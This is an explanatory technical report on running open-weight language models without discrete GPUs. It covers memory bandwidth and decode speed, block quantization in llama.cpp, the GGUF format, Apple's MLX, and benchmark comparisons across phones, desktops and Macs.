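# Running open-weight language models on CPUs, Apple silicon and phone neural processors

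## What a language model needs from the chip that runs it

An open-weight language model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Inference means running a trained model to get output, and local inference means doing so on a machine the user controls, without an outside provider. The usual hardware for this is a discrete GPU, a graphics or AI processor on its own card or module with its own memory. Gamers buy these cards for their desktops, and data centers install larger versions by the thousand. Governments that want to limit access to advanced AI have aimed their trade rules mainly at the larger versions.

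Even if a government restricted discrete GPUs of every size, people could still run language models on the many laptops, desktops and phones that have no graphics card. A device's memory capacity limits the size of the model it can hold, and the speed at which its processor can read that memory mostly determines how fast the model generates text. Arithmetic speed, which chip makers advertise and export rules measure, matters less than one might expect.

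### The kinds of processor

The CPU, or central processing unit, is the general-purpose processor that runs the operating system and ordinary programs. It has relatively few, powerful cores and handles irregular work well. A GPU has many simpler cores that perform the same operation on many numbers at once, which suits matrix multiplication, most of the work in a language model. An NPU, or neural processing unit, is an even more specialized, low-power block inside a phone or laptop chip that does little besides neural-network arithmetic.

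Cai, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your NPU Ready for LLMs?*, measured the CPU, GPU and NPU in a Xiaomi 15, a flagship phone from 2024. The GPU's peak computing speed was roughly ten times the CPU's, and the NPU's was nearly four times the GPU's, though at lower numerical precision. The NPU is less flexible, because programmers usually have to use the chip vendor's own software, which supports only certain operations.

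In current Macs and phones, the GPU is one block of a larger chip, next to the CPU and the NPU, rather than a discrete part. The blocks share a single pool of memory, called unified memory in computers, whereas a graphics card has its own. The M6, which Apple (2026) introduced in August, combines a 12-core CPU, a 12-core GPU and two 16-core NPUs, which Apple calls Neural Engines. Apple's largest chip, the M5 Ultra, has up to 80 GPU cores. Phone chips have the same layout on a smaller scale. Qualcomm's Snapdragon 8 Elite Extreme Gen 6, a phone chip from September 2026, has eight CPU cores, an Adreno GPU and a Hexagon NPU. Its GPU now includes dedicated circuits for matrix arithmetic. *The Snapdragon 8 Elite Extreme Gen 6 is a giant upgrade* (Simons, 2026) reports Qualcomm's confirmation that software other than games can use these circuits.

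So a machine with no discrete GPU usually still has a GPU. A rule restricting graphics cards would miss the GPUs in Macs and phones, but extending it to all GPUs would cover nearly every phone and laptop on sale.

### Prefill and decode

A language model is stored as a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, arranged in layers of matrices. The software splits text into tokens, each usually a word or part of a word. It turns each token into a list of numbers and multiplies that list by each layer's matrices in turn. The final result is a score for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks one of the likely tokens, appends it to the text and repeats the process to get the next one. In an ordinary model, processing a token uses nearly every weight once, in one multiplication and one addition, so a model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion operations per token.

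Inference has two stages that strain different parts of the machine. In prefill, the model processes the prompt. All the prompt's tokens are available from the start, so the processor can fetch a block of weights from memory once and apply it to hundreds or thousands of tokens together. *HyPAIC* (2026), a design study for personal AI computers, describes this as matrix-matrix multiplication. Fetching the weights therefore takes little time per token, and the speed of prefill depends on how fast the chip can calculate.

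Decode, the stage in which the model writes its answer, cannot run in parallel. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, explain that each step produces one token, and the next step cannot begin without it. For every new token, the processor reads the weights again and multiplies each matrix by a single list of numbers. It uses each weight only once per token, so the arithmetic units spend most of their time idle. Memory bandwidth, the number of gigabytes per second that the processor can read from memory, therefore limits the speed of decode.

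Engineers express the trade-off with the roofline model, which *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) applies to inference:

operations per second ≤ the smaller of P and B × I

Either arithmetic speed or memory bandwidth limits how fast a chip can run a task, depending on the task's arithmetic intensity, which is the number of operations it performs for each byte it fetches. In a model stored at 4.5 bits per weight, a typical figure for home use, each weight occupies about 0.56 bytes and takes part in two operations, so decode has an intensity of about 3.6 operations per byte. The GPU in the Xiaomi 15 can perform about 4.2 trillion operations per second and read about 60 gigabytes per second, or 70 operations per byte. Decode can therefore use only about 5% of the GPU's arithmetic capacity. Prefill with a 1,000-token prompt has about a thousand times the intensity of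 decode, so arithmetic speed becomes the limit.

On these figures, the switch comes at a prompt of about 20 tokens. *SPAD* (2025), which proposes separate chips for prefill and decode, notes the same exception on data-center hardware, where bandwidth limits prefill for very short prompts. It also notes that arithmetic limits decode when a server handles enough users at once, because it reuses each weight across all of them, which is rarely an option for one person at home.

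Cai and colleagues' measurements on the Xiaomi 15 support the theory. They ran Qwen 2.5 7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with 4-bit weights and 256-token workloads. In prefill, the best results were 58 tokens per second on the CPU, 142 on the GPU and 1,021 on the NPU. In decode, they were 13.2, 12.7 and 13.6. The fastest processor was more than 17 times as fast as the slowest in prefill but only about 7% faster in decode, because all three use the same memory. The NPU runs also rounded the model's intermediate results, which reduced accuracy somewhat, and with smaller models the NPU was slower than the others in decode. The arithmetic per token is about the same in both stages, so the NPU's drop from 1,021 to 13.6 tokens per second is almost entirely due to time spent fetching data.

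A large data center can run prefill and decode on separate groups of machines, but on a personal computer, as *HyPAIC* points out, both stages usually have to share the same hardware. Slow arithmetic delays the first word of the answer, and slow memory makes the rest appear slowly. Arithmetic speed matters more when the input is long. At the GPU's rate of 142 tokens per second, the phone would need 70 seconds to process a 10,000-token document before it could start to answer. Reasoning models depend more on memory speed because they write out long chains of intermediate steps before the final answer. *Understanding Inference Scaling for LLMs* (2026) logged hardware use on an 8-billion-parameter model and several larger ones, and found that reasoning workloads consist almost entirely of decode.

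### How much memory a model takes

A model has to fit in memory before its speed matters at all. (Software can also fetch weights from disk as it goes, but far more slowly.) The requirement is easy to estimate:

memory in bytes = parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8, plus the KV cache

Developers commonly release weights at 16 bits each, so an 8-billion-parameter model takes up 16 GB. Quantization shrinks the model by rounding each weight so it can be stored in fewer bits. The model loses some accuracy, and loses more as the number of bits falls. At 4.5 bits per weight, the same model takes up 4.5 GB. The extra half bit accounts for the scale factors that common file formats store with each small block of weights.

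Real files are slightly larger than the rule suggests. *GreenBench* (Kannan, Firke and colleagues, 2026) lists five popular models in one widely used 4-bit format. Two models labelled 7B take 4.4 and 4.7 GB, and a 9B model takes 5.4 GB. The five models use between 4.6 and 5.4 bits per nominal parameter rather than 4, partly because the format keeps some weights at higher precision and partly because the models' names usually round the parameter counts down.

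The KV cache takes up more memory as the text gets longer. To produce a new token, the model has to relate it to all the earlier ones. Each layer does this with two lists of numbers for every earlier token, a key and a value, which the software stores to avoid recomputing them at every step. In Llama 3.1 8B, a model of this size from Meta, the keys and values for one token come to 2,048 numbers in each of 32 layers. At two bytes per number, that makes about 131,000 bytes per token. A conversation of 1,000 tokens adds only 0.13 GB. At 32,000 tokens, the longest text that Qualcomm's new phone chips support according to Simons, the cache reaches 4.2 GB, nearly as much as the quantized weights. The amount stored per token varies a good deal between models, since designers have found several ways to reduce it, and software can also quantize the cache.

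### The ceiling on decode speed

If the processor has to read a certain number of bytes for each token, it cannot write tokens faster than it can read those bytes:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

For an ordinary model in a short conversation, the bytes read per token equal the size of the weights. The 8-billion-parameter model at 4.5 bits therefore requires reading 4.5 GB per token. The only other figures needed are the chips' memory bandwidths.

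Bandwidth is the width of the connection to memory times the rate at which each wire carries data. Ma and Patterson put one DDR5-6400 module, a standard type of desktop memory, at 51 GB/s. Most desktops read two modules side by side, which gives about 102 GB/s, or about 90 GB/s with the slower DDR5-5600 grade. MacRumors' *Apple Unveils M5 Chip With Next-Generation GPU* (2025) gives 153 GB/s for the M5, the base chip in Apple's 2025 laptops. The newer M6 reaches 170 GB/s. The M5 Ultra reaches 1,200 GB/s by joining two M5 Max chips, which Apple (2026) rates at up to 614 GB/s each.

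Memory bandwidth varies more among phones. The Snapdragon 8 Elite Extreme Gen 6 reaches 113.8 GB/s with LPDDR6, the newest kind of phone memory, but Hüber reports in *Smartphone-SoC* that most manufacturers have paired it with the older and cheaper LPDDR5X, which limits it to 84.8 GB/s. Apple's A20 Pro reportedly reaches about 115 GB/s with the older memory and a wider connection. By comparison, Nvidia's top gaming card, the GeForce RTX 5090, is a discrete GPU with a 512-bit memory connection, eight times the width of a single desktop module's. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 Founders Edition* lists its bandwidth as 1.79 TB/s.

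The table gives the formula's result for each machine, both for a short conversation and with 32,000 tokens in the cache. In the second case, the processor has to read about 8.7 GB per token.

| Machine | Memory | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Ceiling, short text (tokens/s) | Ceiling, 32,000 tokens of text (tokens/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship phone, LPDDR5X | 16 GB | 85 | 19 | 10 |
| Flagship phone, LPDDR6 | 16 GB | 114 | 25 | 13 |
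| Desktop CPU, two DDR5-5600 modules | 128 GB | 90 | 20 | 10 |
| Apple M5 | up to 32 GB | 153 | 34 | 18 |
| Apple M5 Ultra | up to 512 GB | 1,200 | 267 | 138 |
| GeForce RTX 5090 (discrete GPU) | 32 GB | 1,790 | 398 | 206 |

The memory figure for phones is typical of recent flagships, and the one for the desktop assumes two 64 GB modules.

Most people read about five tokens per second, so every machine in the table could write ordinary prose from this model faster than its owner could read it. But if a model generated 5,000 tokens of reasoning before answering, the owner would wait more than four minutes on the DDR5 desktop, compared with 19 seconds on the M5 Ultra and 13 seconds on the graphics card.

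These are upper limits, and real machines fall short of them, partly because no processor gets the full rated bandwidth from its memory. On the Xiaomi 15, Cai and colleagues measured 57 to 60 GB/s for the CPU and the GPU, and less than 40 GB/s for the NPU on its direct path to memory. At 60 GB/s, the limit for the 8-billion-parameter model would be 13 tokens per second, well below the table's figures for newer phones. The formula's prediction is close when it uses the measured bandwidth. Seven billion parameters at 4.5 bits each take 3.9 GB, which gives a limit of about 15 tokens per second, and the phone's CPU reached 13.2 with Qwen 2.5 7B.

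Speculative decoding can get past this ceiling by producing more than one token per reading of the large model's weights. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass. The gain depends on how often the large model accepts the draft.

In the table, the graphics card decodes about 20 times as fast as an ordinary desktop CPU but only one and a half times as fast as the M5 Ultra, which a restriction on discrete GPUs would not cover. Much of the advantage of large GPUs is in arithmetic speed, most of which goes unused when decoding for a single user. Ma and Patterson note that the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's data-center GPUs (at 64-bit precision) rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their bandwidth rose only 17-fold. Data-center GPUs also have a large lead in bandwidth because they have stacks of memory chips mounted right beside the processor.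 One stack of the 2026 generation delivers up to 2,048 GB/s, more than the whole RTX 5090, and Nvidia's newest data-center GPUs carry eight.

The machines rank differently once memory capacity is considered. At 4.5 bits per weight, the RTX 5090's 32 GB can hold at most about 57 billion parameters, with no room left for the KV cache. On the same basis, the desktop's 128 GB can hold about 228 billion, and an M5 Ultra with 512 GB, a version Apple scheduled for late October 2026, can hold about 910 billion. A 70-billion-parameter model takes 39 GB, so it does not fit on the graphics card. Part of it can stay in the computer's main memory, but the slower memory then limits the speed of that part. The M5 Ultra holds the whole model and can generate at most about 30 tokens per second. The desktop also holds it, but its limit is little more than two tokens per second, which is uncomfortably slow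 for conversation and impractical for long chains of reasoning.

Mixture-of-experts models ease that last problem. In a dense model, every token passes through all the weights. A mixture-of-experts model divides the largest part of each layer into many blocks, called experts (256 in DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model), and a small routing network selects a few of them for each token. All the experts have to be in memory, because the next token may need any of them, but the processor reads only the selected, or active, ones. The memory rule therefore applies to the total number of parameters, while the decode ceiling depends on the number of active parameters.

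A mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active for each token, occupies about 17 GB at 4.5 bits per parameter, but the processor reads only 1.7 GB per token. The DDR5 desktop can therefore generate at most 53 tokens per second, compared with 5 for a dense model of the same total size. Prefill also needs only a tenth of the arithmetic per token. Simons reports that the Snapdragon 8 Elite Extreme Gen 6 supports mixture-of-experts models of up to 30 billion parameters. A phone with 16 GB of memory could not hold this model at 4.5 bits, but at 3 bits it would shrink to about 11 GB.

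Ma and Patterson list mixture-of-experts designs among the trends that make data-center inference harder, because the models need much more memory and have to be spread across more chips. These designs suit a home machine with plenty of slow memory, which has enough space for such a model but lacks the bandwidth that a dense model of the same size would need.

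## llama.cpp: running Meta's LLaMA on a laptop processor

At the start of 2023, few people could run a good language model at home. The companies with the best models kept the weights private, and a model as large as OpenAI's GPT-3 needed several data-center GPUs. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), published on February 24, announced smaller models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. Meta offered the weights to researchers under a noncommercial license and decided on applications case by case.

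These limits lasted about a week. On March 3, someone posted a torrent link on the forum 4chan that let people download the model from one another, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reported that Meta appeared to be filing takedown requests, but by then anyone could find a copy.

Meta's own code for running LLaMA required an Nvidia GPU and CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform (Willison, 2026, *ggml.ai joins Hugging Face to ensure the long-term progress of Local AI*). On the evening of March 10, a week after the weights leaked, Georgi Gerganov, a developer in Sofia, published llama.cpp, a small program in C and C++ that ran LLaMA on the CPU and needed no other software libraries. Gerganov (2023), in *llama.cpp*, wrote that the main goal was to run the model on a MacBook with 4-bit weights,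 and that he had "hacked" the program in an evening and had no idea if it worked correctly.

In the first test log published with llama.cpp, the 7B model took 54.5 milliseconds per token on a MacBook, or about 18 tokens per second. A longer run that night averaged 61.4 milliseconds, or 16 tokens per second. The weights took up about 4.2 GB, so the CPU was reading roughly 77 GB of weights per second in the first run, not far below the full memory bandwidth of an ordinary DDR5 desktop.

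The first version handled only the 7B model, and its text usually became incoherent after 30 or 40 tokens. It did not support Windows, and quantization did not yet work on x86, the processor family that Intel and AMD make. The same night, Gerganov fixed a bug that had garbled the output. llama.cpp's slightly later description, *Inference of Facebook's LLaMA model in pure C/C++*, already lists x86 support and all four model sizes.

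In *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*, Willison (2023) describes running the 7B model on a laptop that first night and the 13B model the next morning. Meta had reported that the 13B model beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on most benchmarks. By March 13, other users had the 7B model running on a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap single-board computer, at about 10 seconds per token, and on a Pixel 6 phone at 26 seconds per token. Those speeds were too slow for practical use, but the program needed no special hardware.

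### Block quantization

At 16 bits per weight, the 7B model would have filled 13 GB of memory, more than many laptops had free. Gerganov's program stored each weight in about 4 bits using block quantization, which rounds small groups of weights separately.

The simplest 4-bit format, called Q4_0, cuts each matrix into blocks of 32 weights. It stores one scale for the block and a whole number between −8 and 7 for each weight. To recover a weight, the program multiplies the two:

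weight ≈ scale × integer

Suppose the weight farthest from zero in a block is −0.080. The converter sets the scale to 0.080 ÷ 8 = 0.010, so that this weight becomes exactly −8. It divides the other 31 weights by 0.010 and rounds them to the nearest integer. Four of the 32 might look like this:

| Original weight | Divided by the scale | Stored integer | Recovered weight | Size of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
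| −0.080 | −8.0 | −8 | −0.080 | 0 |
| 0.047 | 4.7 | 5 | 0.050 | 0.003 |
| −0.023 | −2.3 | −2 | −0.020 | 0.003 |
| 0.004 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.004 |

The 32 integers take 128 bits and the scale takes 16, so the block takes 144 bits, or 4.5 bits per weight. At 16 bits per weight, the same block would take 512 bits. The first release used a 32-bit scale, so its files came to 5 bits per weight. llama.cpp's developers switched to the 16-bit scale in May 2023.

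Rounding changes a weight by at most half a step, which is 0.005 in this block. The exception is a positive weight near 0.080, which can change by more because the integers stop at 7. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) gives the standard approximation, which treats all errors of up to half a step in either direction as equally likely. The typical error is then the step divided by √12, or about 0.003 here. Each extra bit roughly halves the step, which cuts the variance of the error to about a quarter.

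The blocks are small to limit the effect of rare large weights. If a whole matrix shared one scale, a single weight of −0.8 would increase the step between representable values to 0.1, and every weight smaller than 0.05 in magnitude would round to zero. With blocks, that weight reduces the precision of only the 31 others in its block. Blocks of 16 would limit the damage further, but the extra scales would increase storage to 5 bits per weight.

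### The K formats

In April 2023, the contributor Iwan Kawrakow (ikawrakow) proposed in *QX_4 quantization* that the scales be quantized too, so that they take less memory. Kawrakow and Gerganov then added a family of such formats, marked with a K, to ggml, the library that does llama.cpp's arithmetic.

A K format collects 256 weights into a super-block. In the 4-bit version, Q4_K, the super-block contains eight blocks of 32. Each block has a 6-bit scale and a 6-bit minimum, and two 16-bit numbers shared by the whole super-block, D and M, turn these into real values:

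weight ≈ (D × block scale) × integer − (M × block minimum)

The integers take 1,024 bits, the scales and minimums take 96, and the two shared numbers take 32. The total is 1,152 bits for 256 weights, or 4.5 bits per weight. This is the same as Q4_0, but each block now has a minimum as well as a scale. If a block's weights run from −0.02 to 0.08, the sixteen levels can cover just that range, with steps of about 0.007 rather than 0.010.

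The 2-bit version, Q2_K, has only four levels per weight, so it uses smaller blocks to compensate. In ggml's layout, a super-block holds 16 blocks of 16 weights, and each block has a 4-bit scale and a 4-bit minimum. The format uses about 2.6 bits per weight.

The letters S, M and L at the end of a format's name stand for small, medium and large mixes of these formats within one file. Q4_K_M, a common choice for home use, averages about 4.9 bits per weight across the file in Kurt's tests.

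### How much quality the model loses

Kurt converted Llama 3.1 8B into 13 of these formats and ran each on five benchmarks covering mathematics, common sense, instruction-following, general knowledge and truthfulness. The table shows five of the results. GSM8K, the mathematics test, is a set of school word problems. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a sample of text, so lower is better.

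| Format | Bits per weight in the file | Average score | GSM8K | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 16 | 69.47 | 77.63 | 7.32 |
| Q8_0 | 8.5 | 69.41 | 77.48 | 7.33 |
| Q4_K_M | 4.9 | 69.15 | 77.41 | 7.56 |
| Q4_0 | 4.6 | 67.98 | 75.66 | 7.74 |
| Q3_K_S | 3.6 | 65.49 | 68.31 | 8.96 |

The 8-bit format had no detectable loss, and Q4_K_M lost about a third of a point. One 5-bit format scored 69.92, higher than the original model, so differences of this size are probably due to chance. The older Q4_0 lost a point and a half at nearly the same file size as Q4_K_M, which shows roughly how much the K design helps at 4 bits. The smallest 3-bit file lost four points on average and more than nine in mathematics, where one wrong step can make the whole answer wrong.

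*GSQ* (2026) tested 2-bit files, which Kurt did not, using Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model from Alibaba. A publicly available Q2_K file scored 38.7% on AIME25, a set of competition mathematics problems. A better method of choosing the rounded values raised this to 52.0% in the same format, so the ordinary file must have lost at least 13 points to rounding. On MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge, the improvement was only one point. Poor rounding also makes answers slower, because heavily quantized models tend to write more before they answer. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the better 2-bit file used 27% fewer tokens than the ordinary one.

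These are small models, and larger ones tend to tolerate low precision better, according to *Towards Green AI* (2026), which tested other quantization methods. The paper also found 8-bit accuracy within 2.5% of full precision in most cases, while 4-bit results depended heavily on the method and task. Even very large models can degrade at very low precision. A user who published *Kimi K3 GGUF* found that a roughly 1-bit version of Kimi K3, a very large Chinese open-weight model, reduced the file size from 1,454 GiB at 8 bits to 553 GiB but raised perplexity by 40%, from 1.35 to 1.88.

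About 4.9 bits per weight is a good choice for someone without a graphics card. The file is less than a third the size of the original, and an ordinary user would struggle to notice the difference in output. Going down to 2 bits makes room for a larger model, but output gets worse, starting with hard reasoning.

### From the file to the answer

llama.cpp reads models in its own format, GGUF, which puts everything the program needs into one file. ggml's *gguf.md* sets out the structure. The file opens with the four letters GGUF, a version number and two counts. Next come labelled facts about the model, such as its architecture. After them is a list of the model's matrices, with the name, dimensions, quantization format and position of each. The weights themselves fill the rest of the file. Developers usually build models in PyTorch, a Python library, and convert them afterwards. Some now publish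 GGUF versions themselves, as the developers of *K2-Horizon* (2026), a recent open-weight family, did.

llama.cpp loads the weights by memory mapping, which lets it use the file as if it were already in memory. The operating system reads each part from disk into its cache when the program first uses it. The program reads that cached copy directly, whereas ordinary loading would make a second copy in the program's own memory. Justine (2023), a volunteer who worked on this change, reported that it made loading 100 times faster and halved memory use. The speedup applies mainly when the file is still in the cache from an earlier run.

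Memory mapping works only if the bytes on disk have the same layout that the program uses in memory. Meta had split each matrix in its larger models across several files, so the volunteers had to write a new format and a converter that joined the pieces. GGUF keeps that design and by default starts each matrix at a multiple of 32 bytes.

Once the weights are available, nearly all the work consists of multiplying rows of weights by the list of numbers that represents the current token. The CPU does this with vector instructions, which apply one operation to many numbers at once. Arm chips, including Apple's, have NEON, whose registers hold sixteen 8-bit integers. The AVX2 registers on x86 chips hold 32, which is one whole block. For many formats, the program temporarily rounds the token's numbers to 8-bit integers as well. It can then multiply a block of weights by the matching numbers in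 integer arithmetic, add up the products and apply the two scales once at the end:

block result = weight scale × token scale × sum of integer products

On most CPUs, reading the weights takes longer than the arithmetic needed to unpack them. When Kawrakow tested the K formats on an x86 processor, the 5-bit file was 22% larger than the 4-bit one and ran about 20% slower, and the 6-bit file was 44% larger and about 40% slower. On Arm, however, the smaller 3-bit format was 22% slower than the 4-bit one because its layout took more work to unpack. On a 96-core Intel server, Kurt found that moving from 16 bits to Q4_K_M raised decode speed from 2.8 to 5.1 tokens per second, but prefill speed only from 80 to 88.

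A computer with a small graphics card can divide the model. The layers run one after another, and only a short list of numbers passes between them, so llama.cpp can put some layers in the card's memory and leave the others in main memory. The user sets how many with one option, `--n-gpu-layers`. The time per token is then the sum of the two parts:

time per token ≈ time for the GPU's layers + time for the CPU's layers

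In 2023, Kawrakow split the 65B LLaMA, quantized to 2 bits, between a CPU and an Nvidia RTX 4080, which had room for 32 of the model's 80 layers. The CPU alone took about 470 milliseconds per token, and the two together took about 330. The 48 layers left on the CPU would account for about 280 milliseconds of that, so a faster card with the same memory would have saved at most about 50.

### Supported hardware

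llama.cpp began on one company's laptops. The table shows the main hardware listed in two project documents from the summer of 2026, llama.cpp's *LLM inference in C/C++* and a later copy of llama.cpp's description. The software for each kind of chip is called a backend, though CPUs also run the program directly through their vector instructions.

| Type | Hardware | Backend or instructions |
|---|---|---|
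| CPU | Arm | NEON |
| CPU | Intel and AMD | AVX, AVX2, AVX-512; AMX; ZenDNN (AMD) |
| CPU | RISC-V, an open chip design | RVV |
| CPU | IBM mainframes | zDNN |
| GPU | Nvidia | CUDA |
| GPU | AMD | HIP |
| GPU | Intel, including built-in GPUs | SYCL |
| GPU | Apple | Metal |
| GPU | Moore Threads (China) | MUSA |
| GPU | Qualcomm Adreno, in phones | OpenCL |
| GPU | Most makers | Vulkan, WebGPU |
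| NPU | Huawei Ascend (China) | CANN |
| NPU | Qualcomm Hexagon, in phones | Hexagon (in progress) |
| NPU | Intel | OpenVINO (in progress) |

Some of the hardware on the list is not yet well supported. Developers still mark two of the NPU backends as unfinished, and a listed chip may run some quantization formats slowly. On Apple computers, llama.cpp uses the GPU through Metal by default. The llama.cpp guide *Snapdragon-based Android devices* explains how to build a single version that runs on a Qualcomm phone's CPU, GPU and NPU.

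llama.cpp's support for many kinds of chip weakens any rule that targets only one. If a government blocked the sale of discrete GPUs, a user could run a GGUF file intended for a graphics card on a CPU or a Mac instead, without converting the model or writing code. The model would run more slowly. In Kawrakow's 2023 tests, a small model at 3 bits took 18.5 milliseconds per token on the RTX 4080 and about 55 on a desktop CPU, both faster than most people read. The difference matters more for long documents and large models. But to stop llama.cpp from running at all, a rule would have to limit memory or bandwidth in every kind of chip in the table.

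Restricting the software instead would be hard, because its license lets anyone copy and change it. Many copies already exist, and Firefox's source code includes ggml's code for reading GGUF files.

### Hugging Face, Ollama and LM Studio

Most people use llama.cpp through applications such as Ollama and LM Studio. These download a GGUF file, choose settings to suit the machine and run the model, so people who aren't programmers can use one after an ordinary software installation. LM Studio has a chat window, while Ollama works largely through short commands and lets other programs send requests to the model. LM Studio can also use MLX, Apple's competing framework.

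The files mostly come from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. A single llama.cpp command can download a model and start it. On February 20, 2026, Hugging Face's *GGML and llama.cpp join HF* (2026) announced that Gerganov and his team were joining the company and would keep working on llama.cpp full-time. They planned to link it to Transformers, Hugging Face's widely used model library, so that new models would work with llama.cpp almost automatically. They also wanted to make local models easier for casual users to install. Willison notes that Ollama and LM Studio had done most of that work until then.

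llama.cpp may soon belong to Nvidia, the largest maker of discrete GPUs, which agreed on September 3, 2026 to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. The sale still needs regulators' approval, and Channelchek's *Nvidia Just Made Its Second-Biggest Acquisition Ever* forecasts that it will close in the first half of 2027. Nvidia promised that developers would not need its hardware to use Hugging Face, but did not mention llama.cpp in the announcement. Nvidia would have a commercial reason to favor its own cards over CPUs and rival chips. If it did, other developers could continue the project from the existing code.

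## MLX and unified memory: large models on a single Mac

If Nvidia neglected llama.cpp on rival hardware, Mac owners could instead use MLX, an open-source framework that Apple's researchers wrote for Apple silicon, the company's own chips. The larger of these chips combine a capable built-in GPU with more memory than any gaming card has, so they are the most obvious hardware that a restriction on discrete GPUs would miss.

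### Why unified memory suits large models

In a PC with a graphics card, a program copies the weights from main memory to the card before running the model. The card can reach main memory only through its motherboard slot, which carries about 64 GB/s in each direction on a current PC. The CPU can read main memory faster than that, so it usually runs the layers that do not fit on the card.

A Mac's GPU reads the same memory as the CPU, so data doesn't have to be copied between them. The GPU can use most of this memory, though macOS keeps some for itself and other programs. RigBase's *Apple M5 Ultra 64-core 256GB (oMLX oQ2e + MTP)* (2026), an entry in a database of speeds on home machines, records a model that took up 194 GB on a 256 GB Mac. The model used six times as much memory as an RTX 5090 has.

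Apple's larger chips get their high bandwidth from much wider connections to memory, not from sharing memory, which phones and cheap laptops also do. The wider connections are expensive. Tom's Hardware's *Apple Mac Studio (M5 Ultra) review* priced its test machine, a small desktop with 256 GB of memory and 4 TB of storage, at $12,299 and noted that owners cannot add memory later.

### How MLX works

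MLX is a general library for working with arrays, which are grids of numbers such as a matrix of weights. A companion package, MLX LM, uses it to run language models. MLX arrays sit in memory shared by the CPU and GPU, and the programmer chooses which processor runs each operation. In most other array libraries, each array belongs to one processor, and the programmer has to move it before another processor can use it.

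MLX also uses lazy evaluation. When a program calls for a matrix multiplication, MLX adds it to a graph of pending operations instead of running it immediately. It runs the graph when the program needs a result, such as the next token. MLX can therefore send the GPU the work for a whole token in a few large batches. The CPU can also prepare the next token's graph while the GPU works on the current one.

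*Evaluating the Applicability of LLM Inference Optimizations on Apple Silicon* (Yemets, Yaroshevych and colleagues, 2026) reports timings for token generation on an M4 Pro. The CPU spent 0.54 milliseconds per token preparing the graph, but nearly all of that time overlapped with the GPU's work. A token took 6.04 milliseconds, compared with 6.53 when the program waited for each result.

MLX LM has built-in quantization and can convert a 7-billion-parameter model from Hugging Face to 4 bits in a few seconds with one command. Its usual 4-bit format stores a scale and an offset for each group of 64 weights, much like llama.cpp's block formats, and also comes to 4.5 bits per weight.

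### Apple's tests of the M4 and M5

With the M5, Apple added a matrix unit to each GPU core. These units, which Apple calls Neural Accelerators, are separate from the Neural Engine, the chip's NPU. A matrix unit multiplies small blocks of two matrices at once and uses each number several times after loading it. This speeds up prefill but does little for decode, where the unit can reuse almost none of the numbers it loads.

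Apple compared two MacBook Pros, one with an M4 and one with an M5 and 24 GB of memory. On each, six models processed a 4,096-token prompt and then generated 128 tokens. The table shows the M5's speedup over the M4.

| Model | Weights | Memory used (GB) | Time to first token | Decode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 16-bit | 4.4 | 3.57× | 1.27× |
| Qwen3 8B | 16-bit | 17.5 | 3.62× | 1.24× |
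| Qwen3 8B | 4-bit | 5.6 | 3.97× | 1.24× |
| Qwen3 14B | 4-bit | 9.2 | 4.06× | 1.19× |
| gpt-oss-20b (mixture of experts) | 4-bit | 12.1 | 3.33× | 1.24× |
| Qwen3 30B (3B active) | 4-bit | 17.3 | 3.52× | 1.25× |

The decode ceiling predicts the last column well. Both machines read the same number of bytes per token, so the size of the model cancels out and only the bandwidths matter:

153 GB/s ÷ 120 GB/s ≈ 1.28

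All six models were slightly below that figure, although they differ greatly in size and design. The time to the first token depends on arithmetic speed instead, and the matrix units made the M5 up to four times as fast there.

With the 14B model, the M5 performs far more operations per second in prefill than in decode. Prefill takes about 115 trillion operations, and the M5 finished it in under 10 seconds, a rate of more than 11 trillion per second. Decode can reach at most about 19 tokens per second, which requires only about half a trillion operations per second. The 30B model produced its first token in under 3 seconds, sooner than the 14B model, because it uses only 3 billion parameters for each token.

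Apple measured these results itself, in short runs on a laptop it was selling. The decode figures are believable because they follow from the memory bandwidths. The prefill gain depends more on software, since MLX needs macOS 26.2 or later to use the matrix units.

### Five frameworks on one Mac

Software can matter as much as the chip. Rajesh, Jodhpurkar and colleagues (2025), in *Production-Grade Local LLM Inference on Apple Silicon*, compared five frameworks on a Mac Studio with an M2 Ultra and 192 GB of memory. They mainly used a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, with prompts of 1,000 to 100,000 tokens, and ran each setup ten times.

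MLX decoded fastest, at about 230 tokens per second. MLC-LLM, which compiles each model for a particular chip in advance, reached about 190 and often produced the first token sooner. llama.cpp reached about 150 with short prompts, and Ollama 20 to 40. PyTorch on Mac GPUs reached only 7 to 9 tokens per second and often failed on models of 3 billion parameters or more because it could not handle arrays larger than 4 GB.

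The paper's ranking is more credible than its numbers. It reports 20 to 40 tokens per second for Ollama, but also 9 to 14 milliseconds per token, which works out to 70 to 110 tokens per second. It reports 230 tokens per second for MLX, but this matches neither the 5 to 7 milliseconds per token it gives in one place nor the 11 to 12 it gives in another. It also reports 190 tokens per second for MLC-LLM with 16-bit weights. A 3-billion-parameter model takes up about 6 GB at that precision, so the M2 Ultra would have had to read more than 1,100 GB/s from memory that delivers 800 GB/s.

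The long-context results have a similar problem. llama.cpp slowed to 1.2 tokens per second at 32,000 tokens, while MLX's speed held steady. But Rajesh and colleagues describe an MLX cache that keeps only the most recent 4,000 tokens by default. With that setting, MLX would stay fast partly because its cache would no longer hold most of a long document.

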